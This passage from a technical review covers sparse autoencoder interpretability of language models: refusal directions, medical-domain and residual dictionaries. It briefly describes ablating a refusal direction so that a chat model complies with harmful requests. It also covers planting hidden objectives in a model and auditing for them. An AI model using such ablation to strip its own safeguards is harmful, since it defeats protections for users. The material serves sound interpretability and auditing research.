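Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check on a larger model and a newer design in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They took published dictionaries for five layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B and trained them further on LMSYS, much as Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind did before comparing dictionaries with probes. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. On the chat model's own replies to harmless instructions, the original dictionaries raised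 the loss by 0.13 to 0.18 across layers, and the adapted ones by only 0.02 to 0.04. Yeo and colleagues considered this difference unimportant for their purposes.

Chat data helped again, but the general dictionaries were already much better than the Qwen result might suggest. The comparison does not show how many latents each reconstruction needed, the measure on which the Pile dictionary had done worst.

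### Latents that change their role after chat tuning

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead studied what a general dictionary already contains. In *Feature Drift*, they argue that chat tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on six base models, using 2 billion tokens of web text for each, and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Here too, changing the text had a larger effect than changing the model. Moving from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%.

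The refusal experiment ran harmful and harmless instructions through the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, encoded the activations with the same base-model dictionary, and picked the latents whose average activity rose most on harmful instructions. It then fitted a weighted sum of those latents to the chat model's refusal direction.

| Number of latents | Cosine similarity, latents picked on the chat model | Cosine similarity, latents picked on the base model |
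|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The 64 latents picked on the chat model and the 64 picked on the base model had only 5 in common, so chat tuning had changed which latents respond most to harmful instructions. The chat-model latents also had a causal role in refusal, since removing their combined direction made the model comply with harmful requests about as often as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the combined direction of the base-model latents had much less effect.

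Yeo and colleagues also used base-model dictionaries, and the latents they linked to refusal suggest what such features might do before chat tuning. In ordinary text, several of these latents were active on expressions of caution or a need for approval. One for Llama 3.1 8B was active on advice that only a specialist should carry out some procedure. A model that learns to refuse could plausibly build on features like these.

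*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also applied a base-model dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4o to chats. Galichin and colleagues cite its "misaligned persona" features, which were present in the base model and grew stronger after training on harmful data, as further evidence for drift. But that dictionary had 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as the Qwen dictionaries, and was trained on 136 billion tokens. A general dictionary that large may have room for concepts that a small one doesn't.

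### Where the two results conflict

The measurements hardly conflict. When weights are fitted by least squares, the share of the direction left unexplained is one minus the square of the cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.51 therefore leaves 74% unexplained, even with 64 latents. That similarity is well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach no more than about 0.17. But the reconstruction is still poor and spread over many latents, as the Qwen experiment found for the Pile dictionary. Galichin and colleagues count the Qwen experiment as support for drift, because a base-model dictionary trained on chat data could approximate the refusal direction.

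As a next step, the drift study favours monitoring how existing latents change, while the Qwen experiment favours training a new dictionary on suitable text. Several dozen latents from a general dictionary may be enough for someone who already has a set of harmful prompts and wants to control refusal, but the chat-trained dictionary would be much better for finding refusal by reading latents one at a time. The drift study also trained dictionaries on chat models and chat data, so it could have tested this directly, but it reports only their overall reconstruction, not how well they rebuilt the refusal direction.

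The 74% that the drift study leaves unexplained could consist of directions that chat tuning created, or of old ones too rare in web text to have a latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found evidence that chat tuning does create new directions. They trained a single dictionary on both versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web and chat data, and gave each latent one decoder direction per model. A latent whose base-model direction has almost no length is a candidate for a new feature. With an L1 penalty, most candidates were false, because the penalty had shrunk the base-model direction to nothing or because other latents already represented the concept in the base model. Keeping only the most active latents instead largely avoided this problem and still produced latents specific to the chat model, including several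 for refusals with different triggers.

The refusal direction is also an inexact standard. It is a difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so it can mix recognizing harm with deciding to refuse, which Yeo and colleagues found that models represent with separate sets of latents. This may be why Galichin and colleagues could switch off refusal with a direction that matched the original so loosely. Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 directions for Gemma 2 9B, for cases such as hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any one of the 11 directions made the model refuse almost everything. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reported a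 similar result for questions that Qwen3 1.7B could not answer. Three candidate directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, each turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. If a latent makes a model refuse, that is therefore weak evidence that it matches one particular refusal direction.

### Whether the training data can be too narrow

A reader asked whether training only on refusals would work even better than training on chat data. A researcher on the Qwen experiment was unsure but expected feature splitting. Very narrow text contains few concepts, so a dictionary of the same size would have spare latents for niche combinations of them.

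The L1 penalty favors such combinations. Suppose two concepts occur together, each with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. Two separate latents incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent pointing midway between them can reconstruct the same activations with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. In web text the pair may be too rare for this reduction to justify a latent for the combination, but in a narrow dataset it could be common. The chat-trained dictionary's second latent for harmful requests, the one that often involved sexual content, may be a mild case of this, or it may be a distinction the model really makes.

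Ghosh and colleagues found that choosing training activations for diversity often made the latents easier for another model to explain, although random sampling generally gave better reconstruction. The reader suggested shrinking the dictionary along with the data, which would leave fewer spare latents to split and reduce the compute needed for training. The Qwen experiment, however, kept every dictionary at 32,768 latents.

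## Training on medical text alone

Chat data still covers almost every subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries only on medical text. They trained them from scratch, rather than fine-tuning a general dictionary or training a small one on the general dictionary's errors. They argue that researchers should train a separate dictionary for each domain instead of scaling up general ones.

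Their corpus combined six public collections of medical questions and answers, with about 195,000 items and 50 million tokens. The team trained the dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 49 million tokens for each dictionary. The dictionaries used the JumpReLU design, in which a latent stays at zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. Dictionaries for the 2B model had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 20. Dictionaries for the 9B model had from 16,000 to a million latents, with L0 targets from 20 to about 650. The team compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of general dictionaries that Google DeepMind had trained on the same models with the same design.

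### Reconstruction and explanation scores

The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope at every L0. They also had higher loss recovered, which O'Neill and colleagues plotted without giving figures. The 0% baseline for loss recovered replaces the layer's activations with zeros, which damages the model so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. Small differences in this metric can therefore matter.

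To score the latents, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote an explanation of each one from 40 examples. A language model then used the explanation to predict which of a new set of passages would activate the latent. The F1 score combines the share of these predictions that were right with the share of activating passages they caught, and 1 is perfect. The paper lists ten latents from a medical dictionary and nine from a Gemma Scope dictionary of 32,000 latents, including these:

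| Medical dictionary | F1 | Gemma Scope | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | Forms of "get" | 0.99 |
| The femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | Forms of "used" | 0.99 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| The enzyme catalase in telling bacteria apart | 0.91 | Medical images and imaging | 0.91 |

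The average F1 is 0.95 for both full lists, so the medical latents are about medicine but are no easier to explain. The difference in subject matter rests on examples the researchers picked, and the medical list also has latents for negation and for words such as "except" and "although". O'Neill and colleagues did not check whether Gemma Scope has its own latents for mononucleosis or the femur. In their wider comparison of scores, the medical dictionary had 65,000 latents and the Gemma Scope one had 32,000, so size could explain some of the difference in scores.

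The discussion section also claims that the medical latents allow more precise steering of the model, but the paper describes no steering experiment. The abstract mentions human evaluations of the latents, but the paper reports none.

### What the reconstruction error contains

O'Neill and colleagues also examined what the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, using a method from *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. It begins with the error at each token,

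$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}},$$

and fits the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that best predicts this error from the original activations, by minimising the average of $\|\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{e}\|^2$. The quality of the fit is $R^2$, the share of the error's variance that $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$ predicts.

A good fit suggests that the dictionary missed something linear. Suppose each activation vector has three numbers, each encoding one concept. If a dictionary has perfect latents for the first two concepts and none for the third, its error is $(0, 0, x_3)$. A matrix that keeps the third number and sets the others to zero predicts this exactly, so $R^2$ is 1. Now suppose the dictionary has all three latents but wrongly leaves the third at zero when its concept is weak. The error then depends on whether $x_3$ is below a threshold, and no matrix can predict it perfectly.

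The last step adds the predicted error back to the reconstruction and measures what is still missing. If the dictionary leaves a fraction $U$ of the variance unexplained, the remainder is roughly

$$U_{\text{nonlinear}} = U\,(1 - R^2).$$

*Decomposing the Dark Matter* had already applied this to Gemma Scope, including at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and measured the fit on held-out activations. Across the dictionaries it studied, $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as dictionaries became wider or less sparse. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear part of the error at layer 20 stayed about the same regardless of dictionary width. To compare the two parts of the error, the researchers trained a new dictionary on each. The dictionary trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability.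 The linear part therefore seems to contain more unlearned concepts, although the difference is modest.

O'Neill and colleagues found that a linear map predicted less of the error for their medical dictionaries than for Gemma Scope, and that the nonlinear remainder was larger. They concluded that the medical dictionaries had learned most of the linear structure, leaving a smaller, more purely nonlinear error.

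The total error can be smaller, but its nonlinear part cannot be, as the paper also suggests, because $U_{\text{nonlinear}}$ is a share of all the variance in the activations. For example, a general dictionary might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linearly predictable, for a nonlinear remainder of 15%. A medical dictionary might leave 20% unexplained, a tenth of it linearly predictable, for a remainder of 18%. The medical dictionary would then have less total error but more nonlinear error.

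That extra error may come from the medical dictionaries themselves. *Decomposing the Dark Matter* tested this with artificial activations built from a dictionary's own latents, so the correct answer was known. The estimated nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with noise added to the reconstruction but only 0.14 with noise added to the activations, which showed up mostly in the linear error. A good linear fit can therefore also come from dense structure, which is spread over too many directions for any sparse dictionary to learn, and a poor fit does not rule out missing concepts.

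### Judging a domain dictionary on its own domain

O'Neill and colleagues compared the dictionaries on medical text. Their own dictionaries had trained on medical text alone, while it made up only a small part of Gemma Scope's training data. Theirs should therefore do better on this test, as in the Qwen experiment, where matching the training text to the test text made a difference of about six percentage points. The gain here is larger, but there is no equivalent test on web text to show what the medical dictionaries lost. There is also no control trained with the same code on 49 million tokens of general text, which would separate the effect of the subject from other differences in training.

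The training run also used nearly the whole corpus, and the paper describes no held-out set. The explanation scores come from the same 49 million tokens, so some of the gain could be due to overfitting to particular questions.

About 94% of the items come from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues joined each item's question, options, answer and any explanation into one string with a fixed format, so that the dictionary would need few latents for the structure of the text. This probably worked, but it also makes part of every item easy to reconstruct. If the repeated format accounted for a fifth of the variance, and the medical dictionary explained 95% of that fifth where Gemma Scope explained 75%, overall explained variance would rise by four points without any new medical latents.

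Clinical notes look quite different from exam questions. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) review possible medical uses in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They point out that answering multiple-choice questions has little practical use, and they recommend continued checks on clinical data unlike the training data.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, ran a test of this kind at the health company Doctolib. They trained dictionaries on embeddings from CURE, a collection of passages from biomedical papers and questions about them, with an extra loss term that pulled each question towards its relevant passages. A language model described each latent using only CURE texts, then predicted from the description whether the latent would be strongly active on other texts. For one dictionary of 3,072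 latents, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on new CURE texts. The descriptions still predicted activity, but less accurately, on five medical collections the dictionary had not trained on, with a correlation of 0.33 for the collection most similar to CURE and 0.23 to 0.29 for the others.

Search results followed the same pattern. With 64 latents active per text, this dictionary raised the ranking score on CURE from 53 to 57 out of 100 and lowered it by 4 to 8 points on each of the other five collections. The improvement on CURE came from the extra loss term, which made little difference elsewhere. Some of the decline may come from reducing an embedding to 64 latents rather than from training on medical text, but Bouchacourt and Brison trained no general dictionary for comparison.

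They also asked five medical experts to predict when latents would be active. *Resurrecting the Salmon* has no such human check. The experts' averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The 30 latents came from the 60 with the best automated scores, so the result is little evidence of how well experts could predict a typical latent.

Other medical dictionaries also work on embeddings, so they cannot settle the comparison with Gemma Scope. *MedSAE* (2025) studies MedCLIP, a model of medical images and text, and *Glyph* (2026) uses dictionaries of 8,192 latents for scans, reports and laboratory results. *PSF-Med* (2026) is closer to that comparison because it applies a general dictionary of 16,000 latents to the activations of MedGemma 4B, Google's medical model. It reports that only 0.54% of the variance went unexplained, with about 77 latents active per token. If this figure is right,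 a medical dictionary could explain almost no additional variance. But general dictionaries of this size usually leave far more variance unexplained, and a few very large components of the activations can inflate explained variance.

### Whether rare medical concepts gained latents

Restricting the text to medicine makes common and rare medical concepts alike more frequent. If medicine makes up 2% of general text, a concept found only in medical text becomes 50 times more frequent in a purely medical corpus. A condition mentioned once per million tokens of general text would then appear once per 20,000 tokens, and one mentioned once per 100 million would appear once per 2 million, so the second would still be 100 times rarer than the first.

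If the cut-off is again roughly one divided by the number of live latents, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a general dictionary with 65,000 live latents would miss both conditions. A medical dictionary of that size would capture the first but still miss the second. A dictionary trained on an exam corpus is more likely to capture the topics that examiners ask about often.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a narrow domain, a dataset of bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and the dictionary learned no dedicated latent for this feature, even though every training image showed a bird.

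None of the published results from the medical dictionaries measures how well they capture rare concepts. Explained variance is an average, so rare concepts barely affect it, and the latents in the table concern standard exam topics. The explanation scores leave out latents with fewer than 250 activating examples in 49 million tokens, which excludes any latent active on fewer than about one token in 200,000. O'Neill and colleagues matched Gemma Scope's latents to their own by direction, but they did not count the medical concepts that only their dictionary had. A direct test would take a list of diseases with known frequencies and look for each one in both dictionaries, as Anthropic's team did with chemical elements and cities.

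The latents that did appear may also be unstable, since most latents had not stabilized after 50 million tokens when Ghosh and colleagues trained on web text. This instability did not show up in explanation scores, which did not rise consistently with more data and in several settings were higher for dictionaries trained on less. Medical text is less varied, so its latents might stabilize sooner, but O'Neill and colleagues did not train a second dictionary to check. They suggest training on 2 billion medical tokens as a next step.

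### Whether a modest dictionary can learn a whole domain

*Resurrecting the Salmon* claims that domain dictionaries of reasonable size "can truly learn all required features" for their domain, arguing that little linear structure remains in their reconstruction error.

Rare concepts barely affect that test. *Decomposing the Dark Matter* fitted its linear maps to 150,000 activations. A condition found on one token in 2 million would probably not appear in that sample, so the fit would look the same whether or not the dictionary had a latent for it.

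Theory gives little reason to expect a complete list either. The theorem by Peng and colleagues guarantees that a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ only when

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency in the training data, $C$ is a constant, and $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all features after the $m$ most common. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, this guarantees a number of features proportional only to $\sqrt{m}$, which is 256 for a dictionary of 65,536 latents. The guarantee is pessimistic, and in simulations dictionaries recovered far more. But the rarest features still come last, and medicine has a long list of rare diseases, drug interactions and unusual presentations.

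A modestly sized dictionary might well cover the concepts needed for most exam questions, which would help researchers study how a model answers them. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the dictionary has learned all the features of medicine.

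## Training a small dictionary on what a general one misses

A medical dictionary trained from scratch uses some of its latents for negation and words such as "except", which a general dictionary probably covers already. A residual dictionary avoids some of this repetition. To build one, a researcher keeps a general dictionary unchanged, measures what it fails to reconstruct on text from the chosen domain, and trains a small second dictionary on that error.

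### Predicting the error of a frozen dictionary

Let $G(\mathbf{x})$ be the general dictionary's reconstruction of the activations $\mathbf{x}$, so that its error is $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - G(\mathbf{x})$.

The residual dictionary takes the same activations as input and tries to predict this error:

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j g_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_j, \qquad g_j(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b'_j).$$

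With an L1 penalty, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{domain}}\left[\|\mathbf{x} - G(\mathbf{x}) - R(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j g_j(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{u}_j\|\right],$$

where the average covers only domain text and $G$ stays fixed. The final reconstruction is $G(\mathbf{x}) + R(\mathbf{x})$. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that adding the outputs of several dictionaries is equivalent to listing their latents side by side in one larger dictionary, so a person can search the combination like any other.

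Unlike the general dictionary, $R$ has no learned constant in its decoder. The general dictionary's constant $\mathbf{c}$ minimises the squared error on general text, which makes the average error on that text zero. On domain text the average error may be a nonzero vector $\mathbf{m}$. A second constant could remove it, but that constant would apply to every token of every text, and would raise the average squared error on general text by $\|\mathbf{m}\|^2$. Without a second constant, the combined output equals the general dictionary's output wherever no residual latent is active. If the domain needs a constant shift, a latent that is active on most domain tokens can supply it.

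The earlier calculation of how much a latent reduces the loss shows why this might help with missing concepts. If the general dictionary already has a latent for a concept, shrinkage leaves a remainder of exactly $\lambda/2$. A residual latent trained at the same $\lambda$ can't reduce the loss on a remainder that small, however common the concept is. A concept with no latent remains at full strength. Common concepts therefore stop taking up new latents, at least when their existing latents point in the right direction. The missing concepts still compete with one another for latents, and the ones most frequent in the domain text get them first.

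Some versions, including that of Gadgil and colleagues, feed the second encoder the error $\mathbf{e}$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$. The general dictionary must then run first, and the second encoder receives a weaker signal for any concept that the general dictionary has partly reconstructed.

### Fine-tuning, starting again and residual training on textbooks

In 2024 a researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, compared this method with two simpler ones on Gemma 2B. The researcher started with a general dictionary of 32,768 latents for layer 12, trained on web text. Each domain had its own collection of textbooks on a single subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics, containing 1 to 10 million tokens. For each subject, the researcher fine-tuned the general dictionary on the textbooks, trained a new dictionary of 4,096 latents from scratch, and trained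 a residual dictionary of the same size.

Putting the general dictionary's reconstruction into the model raises the model's loss on the textbooks. The researcher measured how much of this increase each method removed at a given L0. Fine-tuning and the new dictionary both removed slightly more than the residual dictionary. The new dictionary had only 4,096 latents, while the general and residual dictionaries had 36,864 together. The residual dictionary may have done slightly worse partly because the L0 for the residual method includes the general dictionary's active latents, which were learned for web text, whereas the new dictionary could use all its active latents for the textbooks.

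The residual dictionary was better at finding new features. Its typical latent was active much less often on web text than the typical latent from either of the other methods. The fine-tuned dictionary's latent frequencies were almost identical to the general one's.

The researcher measured each latent's novelty by finding its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the general dictionary, separately for encoder and decoder directions. After fine-tuning, both directions were still very similar to those in the general dictionary, and the encoder directions had hardly changed. The encoder determines which text activates a latent, so the fine-tuned latents had the same top examples as before and a reader would interpret them the same way. Fine-tuning had improved the reconstruction by slightly adjusting existing latents, without adding any concepts.

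Two people then rated 100 random latents from the new mathematics dictionary and 100 from the residual one, without knowing which was which. They explained each latent using the text that activated it most strongly, then scored it from 0 to 2 for how specific it was to mathematics. A latent for verbs at the ends of sentences scored 0, one for the word "dimension" scored 1, and one for base cases in proofs by induction scored 2. The residual latents scored higher on average, and a repeat with biology textbooks gave a similar result. The raters also marked the latents they particularly liked, choosing 22 of the 200 residual latents and 7 from the dictionaries trained from scratch. One residual latent responded to associativity in the textbooks but never activated on the comparison web text, so a standard check on that text would have counted it as dead.

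The methods ranked differently on reconstruction and novelty. Fine-tuning is probably the better choice for replacing the model's activations on physics text with as little damage as possible, but despite its better reconstruction score, it would add almost nothing for someone looking for concepts that the general dictionary lacks. The blind ratings are the best evidence for the residual method, because a latent can be rare and unlike any existing one but still be useless. The ratings come from one model and from school and university subjects, which the researcher chose for convenience as a stand-in for subjects such as bioweapons.

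### SAE Boost and forgetting

SAE Boost, which a team at the company T-Tech published in July 2025, applied residual training on a much larger scale. Each residual dictionary had 1,024 latents, of which about five were active per token, and trained on a billion tokens from one domain. The team tested chemistry texts, Russian texts and debates at the United Nations. It also tried fine-tuning every latent in the general dictionary, and extending that dictionary with randomly initialised latents. The table gives explained variance:

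| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary alone | 69.3% | 57.1% | 45.5% |
| With a residual dictionary | 77.4% | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| With randomly initialised latents | 77.4% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.0% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, tested on general text | 51.5% | 44.8% | 51.7% |

The general dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance on general text before any adaptation, and adding a residual dictionary barely changed that figure. Full fine-tuning gave the best reconstruction in every domain but made the dictionary much worse outside the domain it was tuned on, an effect known as forgetting. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the dictionary had 95 latents active per token on general text, up from about 50, yet it reconstructed that text much worse than before.

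In the textbook experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning barely changed the latents. The amount of training probably explains the difference, since a billion tokens is at least 100 times as much text as that experiment used, although the two studies also used different dictionaries. Both results are a problem for someone who wants to add concepts, because light fine-tuning produces few new latents, and heavy fine-tuning of a fixed-size dictionary can produce new ones only by replacing old ones.

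A user can also add several residual dictionaries at once. With the dictionaries for all three domains added, explained variance was about half a point lower on chemistry and one point lower on Russian than with the matching dictionary alone, and it stayed above 71% on general text.

Extending the general dictionary with random latents worked about as well, so it is hard to credit the gains to residual training in particular. The extended dictionary had slightly more active latents per token (56 against 52 on chemistry, 71 against 62 on Russian), which could account for much of its small lead in those two domains. On UN debates, allowing ten active residual latents instead of five raised explained variance by 0.7 points. Another baseline used stitching, a technique for moving latents from one dictionary to another that was developed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*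 (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). It reached only 59.0% on chemistry and 50.5% on Russian.

The improvements are also better evidence about a domain's common features than about rare concepts. If five of 1,024 latents are active on an average token, the average latent is active on about one domain token in 200. On Japanese text, about five extra active latents per token raised explained variance from 34.8% to 69.5%. Features that account for so much of the variance must be common in Japanese text, though they may be rare in the mostly English text used to train the general dictionary.

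The chemistry latents averaged an explanation score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for latents from the general dictionary. But the team tested the chemistry latents on chemistry text and the general ones on educational web pages, so the different texts could explain some of the gap.

### Whether a different direction means a new concept

To check that the chemistry latents were new, the SAE Boost paper lists the three general latents closest to each of five chemistry latents by cosine similarity. The nearest matches for a latent about hydrogen chemistry concerned personal relationships, uses of compounds and synthetic processes. For a latent about energy values in chemistry, one of the matches was much more closely related, a latent for chemical reaction terms.

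Low similarity means little without a baseline, because retraining a dictionary on the same text also produces many latents with no close match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries from different random starting values. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same latent in the other dictionary. About 32,000 latents were trained in each Pythia 160M dictionary, and 42% were shared. For larger dictionaries on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. More than half the latents in a second general dictionary would therefore count as "new". The least active latents were also the least likely to be shared, so rare latents tend to look new even when the training text is the same.

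In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and separated stable latents, which reappeared in almost every run, from unstable ones, which reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones. Many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Taken together, though, the unstable latents from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space, which each run divided differently. A residual dictionary could likewise find a real region for chemistry while its individual latents depended on the random initialization.

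The residual latents in the textbook study were more specific to mathematics than chance differences between runs would suggest, but some of their rarity may come from residual training itself, whatever the text. Gadgil and colleagues trained sequences of eight dictionaries on the Pile, without domain text, each one on the errors left by those before it. On Pythia 160M, the first dictionary had a latent for programming vocabulary in general, and the last had one for particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". The 2024 comparison did not include a residual dictionary trained on web text and rated in the same way, which would have shown how much the textbooks added.

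Narrow latents can also be a disadvantage, because a researcher may have to combine several latents from a residual dictionary to capture one concept. When Gadgil and colleagues used the single best latent to identify the language of European Parliament documents, the sequence of dictionaries was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 94.2% for one large dictionary. With two latents, the sequence reached 96.3%.

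Whether a latent counts as new also depends on the cosine similarity threshold. Leask and colleagues proposed a more direct test of novelty, which adds one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures whether the reconstruction improves. In dictionaries for GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they chose a threshold of 0.4, so a latent whose highest similarity is 0.5 would count as new in the GPT-2 dictionaries but not in the Gemma Scope ones.

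Even a latent with a similarity well below 0.7 may be a combination of known concepts. Leask and colleagues found a latent for Einstein that they could break down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. If a latent's direction is an equal mixture of three directions at right angles to each other, its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. It would count as new even if the smaller dictionary had latents for all three.

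### Missing concepts and leftovers of known ones

Residual training makes this harder to judge, because the part of a known concept that the general dictionary fails to reconstruct can look like a new concept. Suppose a concept's true direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, but the general dictionary's latent for it points along $(1, 0)$. When the concept is present with strength 1, that latent's best reconstruction is $(0.8, 0)$, which leaves an error of $(0, 0.6)$. The residual dictionary can remove this error with a latent along $(0, 1)$. The new latent passes both tests of novelty, since it has zero cosine similarity with the existing one and improves the reconstruction, but it only corrects a latent for a concept the general dictionary already had.

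Comparing when the two latents are active would help distinguish a correction from a new concept. A correction should be active on nearly all the tokens where the general latent is, while a new but narrower concept, such as base cases of induction, should be active on only some of the tokens that activate a general latent for mathematical proof. Freezing the general dictionary may help find these narrower concepts. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent is active only when another one is. If a single dictionary learned both concepts, training would therefore tend to split the broad latent into separate cases. With the general dictionary frozen, the latent for proofs stays as it is, and the residual dictionary can add a latent for base cases.

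Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling for a related problem, apparently new latents in chat models, and it could be adapted here. For a residual latent $j$, one would find the multiple of its contribution that best fits some target $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\beta_j(\mathbf{h}) = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \|\beta\,g_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_j - \mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x})\|^2.$$

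Because $\mathbf{x} = G(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{e}$, the value for the activations is the sum of the values for the general reconstruction and the error. If most of it comes from the general reconstruction, the general dictionary had already captured most of what the latent adds in its direction. This comparison would detect a latent that only undoes shrinkage, but not the misaligned latent in the example above, because that latent's correction lies entirely in the error.

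Researchers only partly know how much of a real error consists of leftovers. For Gemma Scope, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that shrinkage is a minor factor. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but the predictable part of the error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, whereas an error caused by shrinkage would point in the same direction as them. Replacing the encoder with a more careful search for the right latents reduced the unexplained variance by just 3–5%, so latents that fail to activate when they should are not the main problem either. Larger and smaller dictionaries had their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens, which suggests that some text is hard to reconstruct for reasons other than a shortage of latents.

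Those measurements used broad text. On specialised text, a general dictionary's existing latents may work less well, which would increase its reconstruction error. Dorrell derived conditions that the latents of any optimal dictionary must meet, and found that real dictionaries met them on their own training text but increasingly failed them on text less similar to it. A general dictionary also misses more concepts in specialised text. This would explain the extra linearly predictable error that O'Neill and colleagues found in general dictionaries on medical text, although misaligned latents could also produce some of it.

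A cleaner test is to plant something that the first dictionary is known to lack. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, did this with a dictionary of 65,536 latents trained jointly on four chat models. Through a small amount of extra training, they gave a fifth model the hidden objective of promoting a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's astronomy of epicycles, or belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then fitted a linear map from the shared latents to the fifth model's activations and trained a residual dictionary on what the map failed to reconstruct.

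In all six runs (three random starts for each of two target models), the top-ranked residual latent corresponded to the planted objective. On Mistral, Wu and Che also trained an ordinary dictionary and one shared between two models, and neither ranked the objective first. Intervening with the residual dictionary completely stopped the planted behaviour for every objective in both targets and did not affect matched control prompts. So a residual dictionary can isolate a concept missing from the first dictionary, at least when extra training has made the concept prominent.

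The four reference models determine what counts as missing in that experiment. When the fifth model was Qwen 2.5 7B, the shared latents left 73% of its variance unexplained, compared with 31–41% for the models in the reference group. An error that large must contain many ordinary concepts that the linear map failed to carry over. Wu and Che also found a group of residual latents in Qwen related to emergency powers and law and order, which they present as a difference from the reference group, not as a hidden objective.

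### Whether a billion tokens exist

A billion tokens, the amount SAE Boost used, is easy to find for Russian or chemistry. For a dangerous subject, whether that much text is available depends on how broadly one defines the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from a language model's training data, using a blocklist that excluded 8.42% of documents. The model trained on 500 billion tokens, so if the excluded documents were of average length, a similar filter would collect about 42 billion tokens from a dataset of that size. Most of this would be harmless biology that matched the list, but it would be more than enough to train a residual dictionary on biology in general.

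A single rare concept, however, may provide little text to train on. A concept that occurs on one token in 10 million would appear about 50,000 times in 500 billion tokens. Collecting 500 tokens of surrounding text for each occurrence would yield at most 25 million tokens, and fewer if some passages contain several occurrences. For behaviours such as an AI system deceiving its operators, there may be hardly any natural text.

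The T-Tech team found that residual dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, probably because their latents still activated on text outside the domain. After 200 million tokens, the reduction was below 1%. By that standard, the textbook dictionaries had far too little data, yet raters preferred their latents. This loss matters less to someone who only wants a list of candidate concepts, or who uses the residual dictionary only on domain text.

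Repeating the same text could make up some of the shortfall, as in the earlier experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, but it adds no new contexts. Synthetic text carries over patterns from the model that generated it. The remaining option is to search a large general collection for more real passages like the few already available.

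## Retrieving training text from a few seed examples

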